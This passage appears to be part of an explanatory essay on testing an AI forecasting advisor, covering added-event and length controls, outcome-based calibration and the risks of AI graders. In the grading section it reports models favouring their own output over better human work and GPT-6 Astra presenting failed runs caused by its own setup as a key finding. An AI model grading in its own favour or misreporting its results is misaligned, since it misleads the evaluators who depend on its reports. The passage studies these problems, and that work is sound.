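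The test should also control for length. Some versions should add fifty words of description, such as details of the wheat fields or the rival's shop front, but no new event. The probability should stay the same. If it rises as much as it does with a new event, the model is responding to detail in general. Events that supply a cause are especially worth testing, because adding an earthquake made people think a flood was more likely, and a model trained on human writing might do the same.

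### What outcomes can settle

An advisor could pass the added-event test and still give inaccurate probabilities, which an evaluator can detect only by comparing them with outcomes. Suppose the evaluator collects 100 independent stories and the advisor gives each a 20% chance of coming true exactly as told. About 20 should come true if the advisor is right, but only about 2 if the real chance is 2%.

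Chance is unlikely to hide a difference that large. If the true probability were 20%, the number of hits would nearly always fall between 12 and 28, and the chance of 5 or fewer would be about one in 50,000. Even 20 stories would be informative, because the probability that none of them come true is about 1% under the advisor's figure and 67% under the lower one.

Detecting smaller errors takes far more stories. If an AI gives each story a 5% chance and the true chance is 1.8%, about two in 100 will come true. But two or fewer would come true about 12% of the time even if 5% were correct, so an evaluator couldn't reliably detect the error with 100 stories.

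The stories also have to be independent. For example, 100 stories about 100 bakeries might all begin with the same drought. If the drought has a 50% chance of happening, and each story has a 40% chance of coming true if it does, the right probability for every story is 20%. But the evaluator will see about 40 hits if the drought comes and none if it doesn't. Half the time, an advisor that gave every story the right probability would look badly overconfident. Evaluators should choose stories about different subjects, places and periods, and fix the list before any outcomes are known.

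They should record whether the final outcome happened as well as whether the path did. If the rival's customers switch because its lease ran out, the drought story was false, but the advice to buy an oven was still good.

### Who does the grading

Evaluators with thousands of stories will want a language model to grade them, which is risky if the grader has to judge the quality of an answer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports tests that the research group Epoch AI ran on tasks from its own staff's work. The models preferred their own output to human work that was better, which is stronger evidence of bias than a preference for their own output alone.

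Models can also misread the results of their own tests. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of the same project, in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, which found that greater ability did not reduce a model's preference for its own work when grading and could increase it. Models can also be too generous to people. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports research in which models gave students' essays higher marks than human markers did.

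The size of the bias seems to depend on the task. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) trained models to have different characters and had them score the same stories. The judge's character changed the scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. A grader from another company is a sensible precaution, though on this evidence it won't make the scores neutral. Human graders can be inconsistent too. The students who judged causal chains for Allein and colleagues agreed with one another barely more often than chance would predict.

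Asking a model whether a dated event happened is safer. Dai and colleagues compared their AI grader's yes-or-no verdicts on such questions with human checks, and 96.9% were correct. The added-event test doesn't need an AI grader, because a program only has to compare numbers.

Even a 3% error rate matters when true stories are rare. If 2 of 100 stories come true and the grader wrongly passes 3% of the rest, it will pass about five stories in total, and the advisor will seem more than twice as accurate as it was. Grading each event separately would help, because most false stories contain several events that didn't happen, and the grader would have to misjudge all of them to pass the story. A person should then check every story that the grader passes.
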